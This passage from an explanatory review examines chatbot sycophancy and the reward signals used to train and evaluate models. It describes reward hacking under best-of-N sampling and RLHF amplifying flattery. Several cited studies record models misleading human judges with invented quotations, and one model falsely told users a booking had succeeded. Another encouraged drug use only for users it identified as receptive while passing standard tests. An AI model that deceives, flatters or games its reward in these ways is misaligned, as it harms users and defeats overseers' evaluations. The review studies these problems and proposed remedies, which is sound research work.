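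The objection has some merit for each of these studies. Reframing is a therapist's technique, and people don't always come to a chatbot for therapy. Cheng and colleagues took their verdicts from a forum with its own norms. In a 2025 preprint of their study, they wrote that their human comparison probably reflects American norms and that ideal behaviour will vary between people and cultures. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings they found could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

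Overriding people also has drawbacks. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on vulnerable users, argues that a chatbot that overrides what someone asks for undermines their autonomy and erodes their trust, and that people may stop using it or find ways around its restrictions. The paper also warns that a chatbot that simply complies gives up its duty of care.

One reply is to judge responses by the user's own goals, as Sharma and colleagues do in principle. They argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that a chatbot that substitutes its own values risks disempowering them, even if the advice is meant to help. By that standard, a chatbot that lectured the brother about forgiveness could be as much at fault as one that condemned his sister. But an outsider reading a transcript has to guess his values. Asking him later would help, as it did when people rated shopping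 advice after learning what they had bought, but many of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs never expressed regret.

The objection is weaker when experts and users want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. If someone asks how to remove spyware, an expert who points out that a VPN won't remove it isn't imposing a value on her. Part of the brother's case is similar. He decides whether to forgive his sister, but why she missed dinner is a question of fact, and he may well want to know if he has it wrong.

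Several papers argue that a chatbot can act on an expert's concern without taking the decision away from the user. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares a chatbot to a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in a client's interest, and says a fiduciary gives advice but isn't a moral authority. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) borrows soft paternalism from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Under this approach, the system warns the user about a risk or suggests a safer option, then goes ahead if the user understands and still wants it to.

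Another possibility is to let users choose how much the chatbot challenges them. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes modes that users can select and reverse, with short explanations when the chatbot disagrees. It acknowledges that defaults and labels would still influence them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) favours teaching people about sycophancy, including when it might help, and letting them set their own limits on use. It also reports that people who depend on a chatbot often don't realise they do, so they may be the least likely to set a limit.

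These proposals address how a chatbot should behave, but what a high rating means when experts object depends on whether the rater noticed the fault. In the study by Chi and colleagues, most lay raters missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked. A rater who notices an endorsement and still likes the response may have rejected the experts' standard, but one who misses it hasn't, because they didn't know that the standard applied.

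Researchers could test this directly by asking people to rate advice about their own lives, pointing out what the experts had noticed, and asking them to rate it again. The brother might learn, for example, that the chatbot had stated his sister's motives as fact without any way of knowing them. The explanation would have to avoid telling people that the response was bad. A second group would rate the advice twice without the explanation, to show how much ratings change without it. If ratings fell much further in the first group, many of the original high scores came from people not noticing the faults. If the explanation barely changed the ratings, the paternalism objection would be much stronger.

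## Using one signal in place of another in training and evaluation

A reward model's scores can agree with measured benefit on most responses and still be unreliable when a developer uses them to choose responses. The highest-scoring response is likely to be good, but the reward model is also likely to overrate it, and this matters more as the number of candidates grows.

### Picking the best of many

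The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N sampling*. The language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose a response's score $s$ is its benefit $b$ plus an error $e$, where $b$ and $e$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score is then benefit and half is error:

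$$s = b + e, \qquad \mathbb{E}[b \mid s] = \tfrac{s}{2}.$$

The highest of 10 scores averages about 2.2, of which about 1.1 is benefit and about 1.1 is error. With 100 candidates, the highest score averages about 3.5 and overstates the benefit by nearly 1.8. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

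More candidates still help in this example, because a higher score is always evidence of a higher benefit. That changes if the reward model makes rare but large errors. Suppose 50% of a model's responses are correct, 49% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but so convincing that the reward model scores them above everything else. It scores every correct response above every plainly wrong one. The chosen response is correct if none of the candidates is convincingly wrong and at least one is correct, which has a probability of $0.99^N - 0.49^N$:

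| Candidates | Chosen response is correct | Chosen response is convincing but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 6 | 93% | 6% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

This reward model would look excellent in an ordinary test, because it picks the correct response 98% of the time when given a random pair of one correct and one wrong response. Its average score also keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

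*Reward hacking* is the usual name for a score continuing to improve while the quality it is supposed to measure gets worse. Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-N and several related methods, under fairly general conditions, average quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a rise followed by a fall as a common trend in earlier experiments. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to determine when quality keeps rising and when reward hacking sets in.

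Quality has at most one peak as the number of candidates grows, so a developer can look for that peak and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, does this, but it needs true quality scores for a sample of responses. A developer who has only the reward model's scores can't tell where the peak is.

### When training increases flattery

Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring responses more common, by changing the language model instead of filtering its output. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this affects any trait of a response, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. If a share $p$ of the original model's responses to a prompt have the trait, light training changes that share by approximately

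$$\beta \, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of training and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards of responses with and without the trait. If a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, agreement earns 0.5 more reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, the share rises by about 4 percentage points. If the model never agrees with the belief, training has nothing to amplify.

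Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an unjustified challenge. For each one, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers had told the model whether to agree, so this figure may not hold for responses it would write without that instruction. A second test used ordinary responses and found that best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others.

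A reward model can favour correction on average even when annotators usually prefer agreement. In the idealised case, its average preference depends on the average log-odds of their choices. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing response in each of nine comparisons, but 99% prefer the correction in a tenth comparison. The first nine contribute $9 \times 0.405 \approx 3.6$ in favour of agreement and the tenth contributes 4.6 against it, so the reward model favours correction on average.

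Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt supplies the label, as on Arena, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy, but haven't trained a model with it. The penalty would also require software that reliably detects both false beliefs and agreement, and a model in training could learn to exploit that software's mistakes too.

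### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, seemed to show that training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They rewarded the answers using one reward model trained on Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar answers. The reward for programs depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

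The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers about the stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. Correctness barely improved with training, but approval rose:

| | Stories, Arena reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
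| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable quotations from the stories and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the student judging them had written.

A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases, and it didn't give the reward models the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. In a rerun with full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering, training with the Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to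 72%, where guessing would give 50%.

The critics' own results don't support their claim that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near 50% instead of falling as it had in their rerun of the original setup. The choice of model or prompt must therefore have mattered too. The critics also reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

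Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, since real annotators can't check every long document. The experiment is still evidence about that situation, because people accepted more wrong answers from models trained with a reward that couldn't detect errors. But it doesn't show that RLHF has this effect when the reward model has access to the evidence.

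### Training on user reactions

A model usually has little information about its annotators, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a model might use that information. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users.

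In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model played a therapist, and the researchers set up only 2% of users to reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no change in this model.

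Two precautions worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little in the therapy setting, even at up to 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying about the booking to another form of deception, talking users out of their trips.

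The users were all simulated, and the researchers programmed some of them to reward harmful responses. The study therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

Han and colleagues at Meta tested a milder version on real users. They trained three variants of a chatbot with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave the predictions of their reward model for hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per variant, the small weight raised hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%, from 1,000 per million messages to roughly 1,100 and 1,280.

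The two versions of the chatbot trained on hearts also said goodbye more often, with the share of messages containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%. Such messages had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user was still talking.

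The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well after this training. Its average prediction rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, both within the margin of error of the actual increases. The problem was using hearts to measure helpfulness, since a user can like a warm goodbye without having been helped.

Scores from the helpfulness reward model, which Meta had trained on annotators' preferences, fell from 1.53 for the original chatbot to 1.46 and 1.28. Han and colleagues describe the larger drop as 16%, but the percentage means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's response about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, and nobody measured whether users got less help.

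### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several signals can all miss the same problem, as happened with GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model. By OpenAI's own account, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

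The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

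The A/B tests were not an independent check on the new reward, because the tests and the reward both relied partly on thumbs ratings. If training makes a model flattering because people reward flattery, a test that counts the same reactions will probably favour the flattering version. Claude users gave more thumbs up than usual to potentially disempowering conversations, which suggests that this problem isn't limited to ChatGPT.

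By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI then said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes inviting volunteers to try a model early. These changes address the decision that went wrong, but long-term satisfaction can still differ from benefit, because someone may stay satisfied for years after a chatbot persuades them of something false.

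OpenAI's accounts also don't show how much the thumbs reward contributed. The company said the reward had "likely" amplified the shift, but published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it.

### Learning from what users write next

Users rarely leave thumbs or hearts, and these ratings give little information about what was wrong, so some researchers use the user's next message instead. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a model classed about 82% as containing no explicit feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

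To get more positive examples, the researchers counted a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of approval. They also relabelled some neutral messages as positive if the user had praised a response to a similar request within two turns. After they discarded the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 responses, rated from 1 (the user rejected it) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied). For each response, the reward model estimates the probability that the rating $y$ exceeds each level and adds up the results:

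$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this one has a fixed scale, so it can be used to compare responses to different prompts.

Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues used a model to find complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 labels. With these corrections, the reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, the share of cases in which it scored the helpful answer higher fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

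The larger of the two versions scored 69.7% on a reward-model test designed to mislead judges with style and length, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model. It scored 62.5% on predicting human preferences, below the best conventional score of 64.6%. One would hope for this pattern from a signal that depends less on first impressions, but the larger version beat its best rival on correctness by only about one point in another test.

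Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a small Llama model. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 83.6% to 87.9%, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a model trained with a conventional reward model. This shows that conversational feedback, at least after heavy filtering, can be useful for training, which other researchers had disputed. But no users tried the trained model. The labels also depend on how a model interprets the conversation, and a follow-up question can mean that the answer was interesting or that it left something out.

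A reward model can get better at predicting preference labels without getting better at judging quality. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models extra information, including the length of each response and whether it was a refusal. The models' scores for distinguishing chosen from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But if annotators choose longer responses for no good reason, a reward model that is given the length will reproduce that mistake more closely.

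### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A developer who only wants an average, such as the share of conversations in which a chatbot solved the user's problem, can use a biased judge safely. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, combines many model judgements with a few careful measurements. The judge gives verdicts $f(x_i)$ on $N$ conversations. People then measure the true outcome $y_j$ in a separate random sample of $n$ conversations $x'_j$, which the judge also assesses. The estimate is the judge's average plus its average error:

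$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x'_j)\big).$$

Suppose a model judge counts 80% of 10,000 conversations as successes. People then check its verdicts on 400 others and find that it approved 28 that had failed and rejected 8 that had succeeded. It therefore overstated the success rate in that sample by 20/400, or 5 points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 75%.

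The judge's 80% has a margin of error of only 0.8 points, but it is wrong. The corrected 75% has a margin of about 3 points, which comes from

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0875}{400}} \approx 0.030.$$

The 400 checks alone would give a margin of about 4.2 points. Matching the combined method would take about 800 checks, so using the judge saves roughly half of the human work.

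That saving depends on how accurate the judge is. If it had wrongly approved 50 conversations and wrongly rejected 30, the corrected estimate would still be 75%, but the margin would be 4.4 points, slightly wider than without the judge. A later version of the method gives a weak judge less weight. In this case, a weight of about 0.45 would reduce the margin to 3.8 points.

The corrected estimate is of whatever people measure in the sample, which could be successful orders if they check whether the customer's order changed, or ratings if they read transcripts and rate the service. Estimating the average rating more precisely doesn't bring it closer to measured benefit. The sample must also be random, so it can't consist of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from whichever users chose to leave them.

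The method corrects an average but not the judgements of individual responses, so it can't make a judge safe to train on. It also has to be repeated after training. In the best-of-N example, the reward model overrated 1% of ordinary responses but 92% of those it selected from 256 candidates, so a correction measured on ordinary responses would be far too small for the selected ones.

### Giving each signal its own question

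Developers can also stop treating the signals as interchangeable and use each one for a question it can answer:

| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Which response do readers prefer? | Preference labels from people like the intended readers |
| How did the user feel about it at the time? | The user's own rating |
| Does it contain a particular, known fault? | A model judge that has the necessary facts and whose verdicts people have checked |
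| Is something wrong that no test covers? | Open-ended testing by experts |
| Did it help? | A task result, or a later report from a user who has seen the outcome |

How a developer combines the signals also matters, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores highly for helpfulness, so that a chatbot wouldn't be rewarded for drawing hearts with a needless goodbye. They haven't tested this, and it would work only as well as the helpfulness score does.

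Few of these remedies have been tested against measured benefit. The clearest success is still training on hindsight feedback, as in the shopping experiment. GAUGE checked its model judges against task success, but nobody trained an agent on their verdicts. WildReward made a model's answers more accurate, but accuracy is only part of helping someone. Nobody has yet trained a model with the sycophancy penalty or the helpfulness condition on hearts.
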